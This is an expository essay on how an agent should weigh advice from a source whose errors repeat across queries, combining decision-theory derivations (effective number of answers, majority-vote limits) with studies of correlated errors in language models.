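# How an agent should treat an advisor whose errors are correlated across queries

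## The problem of an advisor that repeats its mistakes

An agent that has to act without knowing enough can often consult an advisor, a source that answers questions but does not act. The agent may be a person, a program that learns from reward, or a language model working through a long task. Whether an answer is worth what the agent gives up to get it depends on how often the advisor is right and on how correlated its mistakes are. When mistakes are correlated, a mistake on one query makes a mistake on another more likely. If the first answer is wrong, asking again then tends to produce the same mistake, so agreement among the answers is only weak evidence that they are right.

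Suppose a coding agent has to make a program retry failed network requests. It does not know which option of the networking library sets the number of retries, so it asks a stronger model, which names one. The agent is unsure, so it rephrases the question and gets the same answer. It takes this as confirmation and writes the option into the code, but the option has no effect because the library's maintainers renamed it two versions ago. The second answer gave the agent no information beyond the first.

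The example is invented, but developers can already buy this arrangement. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) introduced a tool that lets a cheaper model carry out a whole task and consult a more expensive model when it meets a decision it cannot reasonably solve. The advisor reads the shared context and returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop. The developer pays the more expensive model's rates for the text it reads and writes, and can cap the number of calls. In the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic lists a recurring error among the times when the agent tends to ask for advice. Asking then is sensible unless the error came from the advisor.

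A query is repeated if the agent asks the same question again, in the same or different words, without adding information. If the agent includes the error message from a failed attempt, it is asking something new, and the advisor may well answer differently. Claude Code's advisor receives the whole conversation, including the results of every tool the agent has used, so a second call is a repeated query if the agent makes it before running any test, but not if it follows a failed test.

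### Two advisors with the same accuracy

Two advisors can each be right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions but err in different ways. An erratic advisor errs at random, with a 20% chance of a wrong answer to any question, no matter how often the agent has asked it before. A persistent advisor gets the same fifth of the questions wrong every time. An agent that asks each question only once cannot tell the two apart.

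The two advisors differ when the agent asks the same question twice. The erratic advisor is right both times in 64% of cases, wrong both times in 4%, and gives conflicting answers in the remaining 32%. When its answers agree, they are therefore right 94% of the time (64 out of 68). The persistent advisor always repeats its first answer, so asking again leaves its accuracy at 80%. If the agent asks three times and goes with the majority, it is right 90% of the time with the erratic advisor and still 80% with the persistent one.

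This changes how much the agent should spend on answers. Suppose a right decision is worth $10 more than a wrong one and each answer costs 20 cents. Two extra answers from the erratic advisor cost 40 cents and raise the chance of a right decision by 9.6 percentage points, which is worth 96 cents. Two extra answers from the persistent advisor cost the same but don't raise that chance.

Knowing how well calibrated the advisors are would not help either. An advisor is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Both advisors could attach "80% sure" to every answer and be perfectly calibrated. They differ in how correlated their errors are across answers, which is a property of pairs of answers, so a statistic that describes answers one at a time cannot measure it.

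The error correlation, ρ (rho), is the usual measure of that property. It is 0 when mistakes on two queries are independent and 1 when the advisor is always either right on both or wrong on both. If an advisor errs at the same rate *e* on two queries, the chance of a mistake on one, given a mistake on the other, is *e* + ρ(1 − *e*). For an advisor that errs 20% of the time, that chance is 20% when ρ is 0, 60% when ρ is 0.5, and 100% when ρ is 1. ρ also determines how many independent answers a batch of correlated ones is equivalent to.

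When a question has many possible answers, an advisor can give different wrong answers each time it is asked, and the disagreement warns the agent. The agent is left without this warning when the advisor makes a persistent error, repeating the same mistake whenever the question comes up. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) proposed a working definition of such errors for language models in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took the answer a model gives when it always picks its most likely next word, then drew 15 more answers with some randomness. They counted a "self-consistent error" if the main answer was wrong and all 15 others meant the same thing.

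They then tested methods for detecting wrong answers, including one that samples several answers and treats disagreement as a sign of error. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one, so guessing would score 0.5. Across four models and two sets of factual questions, the disagreement method scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied from sample to sample, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. Much of that drop follows from the definition, since self-consistent errors produce no disagreement to detect. But the definition doesn't guarantee that such errors occur, and Tan and colleagues found them in every model they tested.

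### Correlation between askings and correlation between questions

So far, the correlated errors have been in answers to the same question asked repeatedly. Errors can also be correlated across different questions of the same kind, and this has nearly the opposite consequence for the agent.

If the advisor learned about the networking library from an old version, it will probably be wrong about other options that have changed since. Suppose the advisor knows 80% of libraries well and answers 95% of questions about them correctly, but its knowledge of the other 20% is outdated and it answers only 20% of questions about those correctly. Its accuracy over all libraries is still 80%. If the agent checks one answer about a new library and finds it wrong, the chance that the advisor's knowledge of that library is outdated rises from 20% to 80%, and the chance that its answer to any other question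 about the library is right falls from 80% to 35%. If the checked answer is right, the chance that another answer is right rises to 91%.

If the advisor's mistakes were independent across questions, the same check would have settled one question and left the forecast for the rest at 80%. Asking the same question again is worth less when the advisor tends to repeat its mistakes, and checking an answer is worth more when mistakes are correlated across questions. An agent that faces both kinds of correlation should move money from repeated asking to checking.

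Whatever makes an advisor wrong about a whole library of options also makes it wrong each time it is asked about any one of them, so its errors will normally be at least as correlated when one question is repeated as they are across neighbouring questions. But an advisor can also keep giving the same wrong answer about one option while being reliable about everything around it.

The agent isn't told which mistakes are "of one kind". They might depend on the library, the version, the programming language or the way the agent phrases its questions. If the agent groups mistakes too widely, it will stop trusting the advisor on arithmetic because the advisor got a renamed option wrong. If it groups them too narrowly, it will use up queries learning the same lesson many times. Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026) note in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model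 Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* that identical prompts often produce the same mistake, and that a program can learn such a pattern only after it has seen enough related cases. In unfamiliar situations, it may keep wasting its budget on repeated queries.

### The agent's decisions in order

The agent starts with a fallback action, which is what it would do without fresh advice. The coding agent, for example, could leave the library's default setting alone or reuse an answer it stored last week. The agent first decides whether to ask the advisor or take the fallback. If it asks, it can ask again after getting an answer, but eventually it must follow the advice or reject it. If it later learns the outcome, it can update its trust in the advisor.

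The agent has to work out how it would use an answer before deciding whether to ask, because an answer helps only if it can change the decision. The value of advice is the expected gain from asking and then deciding, compared with deciding without asking, before subtracting the price of the query. Suppose the fallback is right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the advisor is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The agent should follow the advisor whenever the two disagree, so the advice is worth ten percentage points of accuracy, or $1 on the $10 decision. If the fallback is instead right 90% of the time, the agent should stick to it whatever the advisor says, so the advice is worth nothing.

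Being unsure is therefore a poor reason to ask for advice. Shihab and colleagues give the example of a situation that is entirely new to the agent but in which every plausible estimate favours the same action, so advice would not change its choice. But in a familiar situation, a little new information may change what the agent chooses.

The agent decides whether to ask again in the same way, except that it now compares getting another answer with acting on the one it has. Correlated errors cause harm at this step, because an agent that mistakes the persistent advisor for the erratic one will value another answer at several percentage points when it is worth nothing.

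The last decision, how far to revise trust, is awkward because the agent usually sees the result of advice it follows but often never learns whether advice it rejected was right. An agent that has lost confidence in an advisor can therefore stop collecting the evidence that would restore that confidence. Correlated errors make this worse, because a single bad answer justifies a large loss of confidence across a whole family of questions.

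### Buying advice and acting on it

The agent needs separate grounds for buying advice and for following it. It decides whether to buy before the answer exists, so it can rely only on a forecast over the answers that might come back. When it decides whether to act, it has a particular answer and must judge the action that answer recommends. An answer can be worth buying and still recommend a bad action, just as a lottery ticket bought at the right price can lose. The agent has already spent the money by then, so the price has no bearing on whether to follow the advice.

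Shihab and colleagues built this separation into a controller for a learning program. The controller uses a cautious estimate of the value of advice to decide whether to buy it, and a certificate to decide whether to act on it. A certificate is a test, independent of the advisor's word, that the proposed action is close enough to the best one. Advice that has not passed is uncertified, though it may still be right. As the price of a query falls towards zero, the agent asks more often, but every answer still has to pass the test. The certificate stops the agent from carrying out a bad suggestion, but the agent has still paid for the query.

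Their experiments also show what happens without the separation. In BabyAI, a set of simulated grid worlds where a program learns to carry out simple instructions, they compared a learner that never used an advisor with one that queried a small language model at nearly every step and followed its advice. On a task of walking to an object, the learner that followed advice made about 3,400 calls and earned an average reward of 0.056, while the learner without an advisor earned 0.093. Shihab and colleagues attribute the lower reward to the advisor's poor suggestions, which kept overriding a learner that was improving on its own. The advisor was weak, with 1.5 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter version did no better when it acted in the learner's place. A frontier model might well have helped, but a learner that always follows advice has no protection when the advice is bad.

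Agents also make the opposite mistake of ignoring relevant advice. In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) paired a cheap model that did the work with a stronger one that advised it, and trained a separate controller to decide when to consult the advisor. The cheap model succeeded on 18% of software repair tasks alone and 48% with well-timed advice. A language model sorted the remaining failures by main cause and attributed 58% to ignored input, meaning that the working model received relevant advice but did not act on it. Human reviewers confirmed the pattern on a sample. Some of the ignored advice may have been wrong, so ignoring it may have done no harm. Still, the stronger model solved 62% of the tasks alone, so an agent that pays for its advice and then ignores it probably loses something useful. Better timing could not fix this, and Sowietzki and colleagues observe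 that it exposed the uptake of advice as the next bottleneck.

Persistent errors make the confusion especially harmful, because a second answer feels like a test of the first. Asking again does test an erratic advisor's answer to some extent, but it doesn't test a persistent advisor's, because that advisor would repeat the same mistake. The coding agent in the opening example needed evidence that didn't come from the advisor, such as the library's source code or a two-line trial run. Anthropic describes Claude Code as working in roughly this way, generally following its advisor but raising the conflict if a recommended step fails or a file contradicts the advice.

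### Where the question comes from

Several fields have worked on parts of this problem, mostly without reference to each other. Decision analysts value information by the decisions it would change, but their textbook cases assume that the decision-maker already knows how the source errs. Computer scientists have studied how many comparisons a program needs to sort or search a list when some comparisons give wrong results. They distinguish fresh noise, whose effect can be reduced by repeating a comparison, from persistent noise, where the same comparison always gives the same result and the program has to compensate by comparing other pairs. In reinforcement learning, where programs learn from reward, researchers have treated a teacher's advice as a scarce resource since at least 2013, when Torrey and Taylor showed that the benefit of a limited amount of advice can depend on when the teacher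 gives it. Human factors, the study of people working with machines, has the longest record of how real agents behave, including operators who follow an automated aid into an error and operators who switch it off after one false alarm.

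## How much a repeated answer is worth

In the 1980s, decision analysts worked out how much several correlated sources are worth together. Their result also applies to one source that an agent consults several times. For example, suppose the agent collects *n* numerical estimates of the same quantity, such as forecasts of a price. Each estimate is right on average but has a random error with variance σ² (the average squared error), and any two of the errors have correlation ρ.

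### The effective number of answers

If the agent averages the estimates, the variance of its error is the sum of *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ², divided by *n*²:

variance of the average = σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n* = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/*n*

Taking more estimates shrinks the term (1 − ρ)σ²/*n* towards zero but doesn't change ρσ², the part of the error that all the estimates share.

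An average of *k* independent estimates has variance σ²/*k*. Setting this equal to the variance above and solving for *k* gives the effective number of answers, which is how many independent answers would carry as much information as the correlated ones in hand:

effective number of answers = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Every answer counts in full when the error correlation ρ is 0, and any number of answers counts as one when ρ is 1. Between these values, the effective number of answers rises towards 1/ρ as the agent asks more times, but never passes it. At a ρ of 0.5, two answers are worth 1.33 independent ones, five are worth 1.67, and the limit is two. A weak correlation matters little to an agent that asks twice but a great deal to one that asks a hundred times. At a ρ of 0.1, two answers are worth 1.8 independent ones and a hundred are worth 9.2.

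Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, derived this equivalence and found the upper bounds "remarkably low". They concluded that, for an agent that pays for information, the value of each further source can fall rapidly and the total can level off well below the value of perfect information. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, still described the result as surprising, because an extra expert who is correlated with the existing ones usually adds so little.

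Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, describe thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine whose forecasts of how many pages it would sell had an average correlation of 0.60. They also show that a formula Hogarth published in 1978 is essentially the same as Clemen and Winkler's. In Hogarth's version, the correlation between a group's average forecast and the truth is a typical member's correlation multiplied by the square root of the effective number. The thirteen forecasters have an effective number of 1.6, so their average correlates with the truth about 1.26 times as strongly as a typical member's forecast does.

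Hogarth's formula uses the correlation between forecasts, whereas the derivation above uses the correlation between their errors. Two excellent forecasters produce nearly identical forecasts because both track the truth, but their small remaining errors may still be independent. An agent needs the error correlation to work out what a second answer adds to the first, and it can estimate that correlation only from questions whose true answers it has learned.

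Variance can also be a poor summary of an advisor's errors. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) compared experts' forecasts with what later happened and found that their percentage errors had very fat tails, meaning that enormous misses were too common to ignore. Averages of such errors may converge slowly or not at all, whatever the correlation.

### Why five matching answers can prove less than three

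With yes-or-no answers, an agent usually goes with the majority, and ρ alone doesn't determine how often the majority is right. Suppose that on 75% of questions an advisor gives the same answer however often the agent asks, and on the other 25% it draws a fresh answer each time. It is right 80% of the time on both kinds of question, and the agent can't tell beforehand which kind it is facing.

If this advisor's first answer is wrong, its second is certain to be wrong on a question where it repeats its answer, and has a 20% chance of being wrong otherwise. The chance of a second mistake is therefore 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 80%, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.75. Five answers are worth 5/(1 + 4 × 0.75), or 1.25 independent ones, and more answers can never raise that above 1.33.

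A majority of five independent answers would be right 94.2% of the time. Here the agent gets that benefit only on the quarter of questions where repeated answers are independent, so its overall accuracy is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 94.2%, or 83.6%. On the $10 decision considered earlier, the four extra answers add an expected 36 cents but cost 80 cents.

The agent might still hope that unanimous answers would justify more confidence than a bare majority. The table shows what it should believe after one to five matching answers.

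| Matching answers | Chance that the question is of the repeating kind | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 81.5% | 82.6% |
| 3 | 85.2% | 82.7% |
| 4 | 87.9% | 82.4% |
| 5 | 90.1% | 82.0% |

As matching answers accumulate, the chance of being right rises by less than three points, then falls after the third answer. On a question that draws fresh answers, three matching answers would be right 98.5% of the time. But such a question produces five matching answers only about a third of the time, while a question of the repeating kind always does. Each further match therefore makes it more likely that the agent is hearing a single repeated answer, which is right only 80% of the time. After three answers this effect outweighs the extra confirmation, and after ten the chance of being right is down to 80.7%.

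A four-to-one vote is stronger evidence for the majority answer than a unanimous vote. If one of the five answers differs, the agent knows that the advisor is drawing fresh answers, and the majority is right 98.5% of the time, compared with 82.0% when all five agree.

This reversal depends on the advisor being equally accurate whether or not it repeats itself, but an advisor may well be more consistent on questions it finds easy. Suppose it is right 90% of the time on the questions where it repeats itself and 50% of the time on the others, which again makes 80% overall. Five matching answers then raise the chance of being right to 89%, because they indicate that the question is easy, so agreement helps in deciding how much to trust the advisor. A majority vote is still right only 80% of the time, since voting doesn't improve accuracy on either kind of question.

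Whether real agreement carries that information has to be tested with data. In Cooke's data on human experts, agreement did not predict how well a panel performed. Tan and colleagues found self-consistent errors in language models, which shows that long runs of matching answers can be wrong, but an agent also needs to know how often such runs are right.

### What an unlimited vote can achieve

Condorcet showed in 1785 that if voters err independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. Ladha showed in 1992 that this still holds for correlated votes if their average covariance is small enough, and Zamir (2008), in *Condorcet Jury Theorem*, extended the theorem to dependent votes in general.

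"Small enough" must mean that ρσ² in the variance formula goes to zero as voters join, because otherwise the share of correct votes does not converge to its average. A committee might achieve this by recruiting people who are less and less alike. An agent that keeps asking the same advisor has no comparable way to reduce the correlation, so its majority vote stops improving before it reaches certainty. With the partly persistent advisor above, a majority vote over unlimited answers is right 85% of the time, because it is always right on questions that draw fresh answers and right 80% of the time on the rest.

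That advisor either repeats itself completely or not at all. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, found the limit for a smoother kind of correlation. They studied votes by different language models, but the mathematics applies to any set of equally accurate and equally correlated answers, including repeated answers from one model.

In their model, each voter has a hidden score on each question, and the voter errs if the score falls below a threshold. The score combines a shared part *U*, which is the same for all voters and reflects how easy the question is, with a private part *V*:

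score = √ρ × *U* + √(1 − ρ) × *V*

Both parts follow a standard normal distribution. Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If each voter is right with probability α, the threshold must be Φ⁻¹(1 − α).

On any one question *U* is fixed, so only the private parts differ between voters, and these are independent. With unlimited voters, the share who err therefore settles at a value that depends on *U* alone. The majority is wrong if that value is above one half, which happens when √ρ × *U* lies below the threshold. The chance of this is the error of an unlimited majority vote:

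Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ)

Turkmen and colleagues estimated that the average correlation ρ between language models' answers was 0.55 on medical questions and 0.90 on film reviews. For voters who are right 80% of the time, the limit on the majority vote's error is about 13% when ρ is 0.55 and about 19% when ρ is 0.90, compared with an error of 20% for a single voter. Turkmen and colleagues also proved that the majority vote is the best way to combine such answers, so another rule would not lower these limits.

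Their ρ is larger than the error correlation defined earlier, because it describes the hidden scores, while the error correlation describes whether answers are right or wrong. Reducing a score to right or wrong discards information, which weakens the correlation. For voters who err 20% of the time, a correlation of 0.55 between scores corresponds to about 0.33 between errors, and 0.90 corresponds to about 0.69. An agent that put 0.55 into the formula for the effective number would conclude that no number of answers could be worth more than 1.8 independent ones, when the correct limit is about three.

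Even after this conversion, the error correlation does not determine how often an unlimited vote is wrong. Suppose an advisor errs 20% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.33. If it gives the same answer every time on a third of questions and answers independently each time on the rest, an unlimited vote is wrong about 7% of the time. If its errors follow the Gaussian model, the vote is wrong about 13% of the time. The difference arises because the Gaussian model includes questions on which the advisor errs, say, 60% of the time. A single answer to such a question is right 40% of the time, but a large enough vote is almost certain to be wrong.

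The two models also give different results for unanimous answers. In the Gaussian model, each further matching answer raises the chance of being right, though by less each time, because a long run of agreement is more likely on an easy question than on one that misleads the advisor. The chance declines after three answers only if the advisor has a block of questions on which it repeats itself whether it is right or wrong.

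Turkmen and colleagues checked their model against counts of how many of twelve language models erred on the same medical question, and the fitted model reproduced these counts closely. This supports using it to describe different models answering one question. It is weaker evidence about one model answering the same question many times, since a single model seems more likely to repeat the same answer every time. To find out whether its advisor fits the model or just repeats itself, an agent would need a record of how often long runs of matching answers were wrong, because pairs of answers can't distinguish the two cases.

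### Asking a different question instead

Computer scientists study persistent noise, under which repeating a question is useless but a program can still learn by asking other questions. In *How to Design Robust Algorithms using Noisy Comparison Oracle*, Addanki, Galhotra and Saha (2021) consider a program that can't measure items directly and has to ask which of two is larger. The source of the answers, called an oracle, is right with a fixed probability above one half, and its answer about any given pair never changes. They note that in practice, repeating a question often fails to remove errors and sometimes increases them.

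If the oracle is wrong about two items, the program may never determine for certain which is larger, but it can get a good deal of evidence by comparing each of them with the rest. Suppose there are 1,000 items, the oracle is right 80% of the time, and the program compares every pair once and counts how often each item wins. The largest item should win about 799 of its 999 comparisons, and each step down the ranking lowers the expected count by 0.6. Chance moves an item's count by about 13 wins either way. The counts can't separate neighbouring items, but they are fairly reliable for ordering two items a hundred places apart, even if the oracle got the direct comparison wrong.

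Addanki and colleagues reach a similar result with far fewer queries. Their method finds an item close to the top, whose guaranteed rank grows only as the square of the logarithm of the number of items. The number of comparisons grows only a little faster than the number of items. When replies are independent, known methods find the true maximum with slightly fewer comparisons, so persistent errors reduce exactness more than they increase the number of queries. The same approach also finds approximate nearest neighbours and sorts items into close to the best possible groups, provided the groups are large enough.

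The form of the question also matters. In a small test, Addanki and colleagues asked crowd workers to help group six photographs of landmarks by location. One photograph showed the Las Vegas replica of the Eiffel Tower, which looks very much like the original in Paris. When the workers judged whether two pictures belonged in the same group, the groups scored 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When they judged which of two pairs of places was closer together, the groups scored 1. Six photographs are weak evidence, but a plausible explanation is that people can compare distances without knowing how fine the grouping should be, which they would need to know to decide whether Paris and Rome belong in one group.

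The coding agent can use the same idea. After the advisor names an option for retries, the agent can ask what that option does, which options the maintainers have renamed, and how a program would turn retries off. If the answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. This works if the advisor's mistake is confined to one question. Addanki and colleagues assume that errors on different comparisons are independent, and an advisor whose knowledge of the whole library is out of date violates that assumption. Its answers can all be consistent with each other and still describe a version the agent isn't using.

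The reasoning behind an answer gives an agent more linked questions to check. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied groups of small language models, which often share a wrong line of reasoning and outvote a member that has the right one. Their method splits each model's reasoning into steps and merges matching steps into a tree that branches where the models diverge. Another model, trained not to favour the more popular branch, then compares the evidence at each branching point.

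Across four systems and four sets of test questions, the method was right about 3.2 percentage points more often than a majority vote. The gain came mostly from questions that the majority got wrong. When at least one member had the right answer to such a question, the method recovered it for 65% of school mathematics problems and 82% of competition problems. The method has nothing to compare when all the members make the same mistake at the same step, as happens when an agent's advisor keeps repeating an error.

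### When one source confirms more than several

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann argued in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that when an agent doesn't know whether its sources are reliable, agreement within one source can be worth more than agreement between different sources, contrary to the usual advice. In their model, a reliable source always reports the truth and an unreliable one answers at random. Matching reports from one source are therefore evidence about its reliability as well as about the question.

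The result is easy to reproduce with the coding agent. Suppose there are ten equally plausible options for setting retries. Each advisor has a 30% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable advisor picks one of the ten at random each time the agent asks. A single answer is right with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 37%. If one advisor names the same option twice, the chance that it is right rises to 83%. If two separate advisors each name it once, the chance is only 76%.

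Two advisors agree on a wrong option less often than one advisor asked twice (4.4% of the time against 6.3%), because both advisors have to be unreliable. But they also agree on the right option much less often (13.7% against 30.7%), since that usually requires both to be reliable. Two matching answers from one advisor are therefore better evidence here than a match between two advisors. An advisor that guesses would rarely name the same option twice, so a repeated answer raises the chance that the advisor is reliable from 30% to 81%.

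Let *r* be the chance that a source is reliable and *a* the chance that an unreliable source gives the answer. An answer repeated by one source confirms more than the same answer from two sources only if 2(1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) is greater than 1. This condition can't hold on a yes-or-no question if an unreliable source answers by tossing a coin, because *a* is then one half. It also can't hold if *r* is at least one half.

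The more serious problem for a language model is the assumption that an unreliable source guesses afresh each time. A model that learned an outdated option will probably name it again. If unreliable advisors always repeat their answers, a second matching answer from the same advisor leaves the chance that the answer is right at 37%, while agreement between two separate advisors still raises it to 76%. In this example, one advisor loses its advantage over two once an unreliable advisor repeats its previous answer, instead of guessing again, about 7% of the time. Bovens and Hartmann's argument is sound for a source whose failures are random, but an agent can't apply it to an advisor prone to persistent errors.

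The 76% figure assumes that unreliable advisors guess independently of each other. Language models may not, because they often learn from the same documents. If all the unreliable advisors took their answer from the same outdated manual, two of them would always agree, so agreement would be evidence that both were unreliable. The chance that the option was right would then fall to 29%, lower than after a single answer.

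## How correlated the errors of language models are

Researchers measure how correlated a model's errors are by collecting at least two answers to each of many questions with known correct answers. They can give one model the same prompt several times, reword the question, add material to the prompt, or ask different models the same question. An agent that plans to consult its advisor again needs the correlation between answers from one model, but the largest studies compare different models, and the two correlations can differ greatly.

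A model gives different answers to an identical prompt only if it chooses its words with some randomness. A setting called the temperature controls the amount of randomness. At a temperature of zero, a model nearly always gives the same answer again, so nearly every error is persistent. Any measurement of how often a model repeats its answers therefore depends on the temperature the researchers chose.

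### What the measures count

The error correlation ρ depends only on whether answers are right or wrong. Researchers who study language models often report a different measure, agreement when both err, which is how often two wrong answers to the same question match. One measure can be high when the other is low.

Suppose two advisors answer four-option questions, and each errs on 20% of them, independently of the other. If every question has one tempting wrong option that both advisors choose whenever they err, they agree 100% of the time when both err, yet ρ is 0. Both are wrong on only 4% of questions, so a second opinion is very useful. If the advisors instead err on exactly the same questions but pick among the wrong options at random, ρ is 1, but their wrong answers match only a third of the time, and the agent sees them disagree on the rest.

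Two advisors mislead the agent when both give the same wrong answer, so the agent needs to know both the correlation between their errors (ρ) and how often their joint errors match. If each advisor errs on 20% of questions and ρ is 0.4, both err on about 10% of questions. If 60% of those joint errors match, they give the same wrong answer on about 6% of questions. If their errors were independent and they chose wrong answers at random, they would do so on 1.3%.

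Some researchers put the average ρ into the formula for the effective number of answers and report the result as effective votes. This calculation leaves out which wrong answer each model gave and hides differences between pairs of models. The crudest measure, how often two models choose the same option, depends mostly on their accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of questions.

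If some questions are hard for every model, ρ rises even if the models have nothing else in common. An agent deciding whether to get a second answer doesn't need to know why errors coincide, but the reason matters if it is looking for a less correlated advisor, because changing models won't make a hard question easier.

### One model asked again

Tan and colleagues called a model's wrong main answer a self-consistent error if 15 extra samples, drawn at a temperature of 0.5, all repeated it. They counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. As the models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. Larger models therefore make fewer errors but are more likely to repeat the ones they make.

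The paper also compares the disagreement method with three other ways of detecting errors. The table gives the range of scores across four models and two sets of questions, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Detection method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability the model gave the words of its answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Model's own judgement of whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
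| Disagreement between samples | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Small classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The other three methods never compare repeated answers, so the definition of self-consistent errors doesn't by itself explain their lower scores on these errors. The lower scores suggest that such errors resemble right answers inside the model. The classifier held up best, but it must be trained on examples of right and wrong answers. When Tan and colleagues trained it on one set of questions and tested it on the other, it scored between 0.69 and 0.79 on self-consistent errors.

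Those models mostly answered directly. Many newer models first write out a long chain of reasoning, and Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested how this affects repeated errors. Althoubi compared two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, each with reasoning switched on and off. In each mode, each model answered every question in five sets eight times, and Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same question matched.

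Reasoning raised that chance in all ten comparisons, typically by about 13 percentage points. On MATH-500, a set of math problems with open answers, it rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model. Several of the individual differences could be random variation. A model that reasons also errs on fewer and harder problems, which might by itself change how often its errors match. To allow for this, Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems that both versions had got wrong at least twice. Reasoning still raised the chance of a match in all nine comparisons that had enough problems.

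Reasoning also made errors less common. On average, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the eight answers were right fell from 37% to 14%. For an agent that votes, the two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, a vote over eight answers removed just under a third of the smaller model's errors in both cases, raising its accuracy from 84.4% to 89.4% without reasoning and from 94.8% to 96.4% with it.

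Without reasoning, the smaller model got at least five of its eight answers wrong on 11% of problems. If each answer had an independent 84.4% chance of being right, this would have happened on only 0.3% of problems.

Errors can also persist in longer outputs. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), models planned a workflow by generating many candidate plans and voting on them. When a wrong plan won the vote with Qwen3.5-9B, the same wrong plan won again in a separate run on 24 of 25 tasks.

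### Rewording the question

An agent that distrusts an answer may rephrase the question, as the coding agent did in the opening example. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of rephrasing. They used a language model to paraphrase factual and mathematical questions, discarded any paraphrases that failed checks for a change of meaning, and gave the rest to 13 models with randomness switched off. Rewording often changed the result. In the most extreme case, a model's answers to different wordings of the same question received conflicting grades for 47% of the questions in a set.

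However, a majority vote over all the wordings changed accuracy by less than five points compared with the original wording, and lowered it more often than it raised it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 answered 94.0% correctly with the original wording, 89.7% with the average wording and 93.6% by majority vote. The vote corrected mistakes that the rewording had introduced, but it did no better than the original question. On the factual questions in SimpleQA, the vote raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by only one point over the average wording.

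For factual questions, Faghih and colleagues took a majority vote over grades (right or wrong) instead of answers, so five different wrong answers would outvote four identical right ones. Voting over the answers might do somewhat better.

Another experiment added context by having models write their own paraphrases before answering SimpleQA questions. Six of seven models gave more right answers, but largely because they attempted more questions. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9% to 12% of all questions, while its wrong answers rose from 40% to 68%. Since the model wrote the added context itself, this is still a repeated query, and the result doesn't carry over to prompts that include a new document or test result.

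An agent can also repeat a multiple-choice query with the options reordered. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) reports tests in which voting across eight orders corrected few errors. Even answers that stayed the same in all eight orders were often wrong, with accuracy ranging from 30% to 66%.

### Different models on the same question

Kim, Garg and colleagues analysed answers from two public leaderboards in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On Helm, 71 models answered about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, 349 models answered about 12,000 questions, most with ten options. There, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 42% of the time on average, compared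 with 13% at random.

Kim and colleagues then estimated which features of a pair of models were associated with more agreement. After allowing for accuracy, pairs from the same developer agreed about 7 percentage points more often on HuggingFace and 2 points more often on Helm. Pairs with a shared architecture agreed about 8 points more often on HuggingFace. Accuracy mattered most on Helm, where two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 14 points more often than an average pair. On HuggingFace, the corresponding increase was about 5 points.

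*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) directly measured ρ, the correlation between models' errors, for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct label. Over 1,000 items the average ρ was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones. They were worth 2.35 and 2.48 on two other sets of language questions, and 1.99 on a test of choosing the better of two responses.

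All nine judges were right on 290 of the 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51. Independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one item. The nine voted unanimously on 319 items, so they all chose the same wrong label on 29. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, whereas Kohli estimated that independent judges would have reached about 94%. The best single judge was about as accurate as the panel on this test, at 71.8%, and beat it by between 2.5 and 6.5 points on the other three tests.

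Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found a similar pattern with 15 models and 305 four-option questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 90.5%. They conclude that voting does not help, which holds for an agent that knows which model is best. But the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, and the average accuracy of all 15 was about 75%, so an agent with no record of which was best would have gained nearly ten points on average by voting instead of picking one at random.

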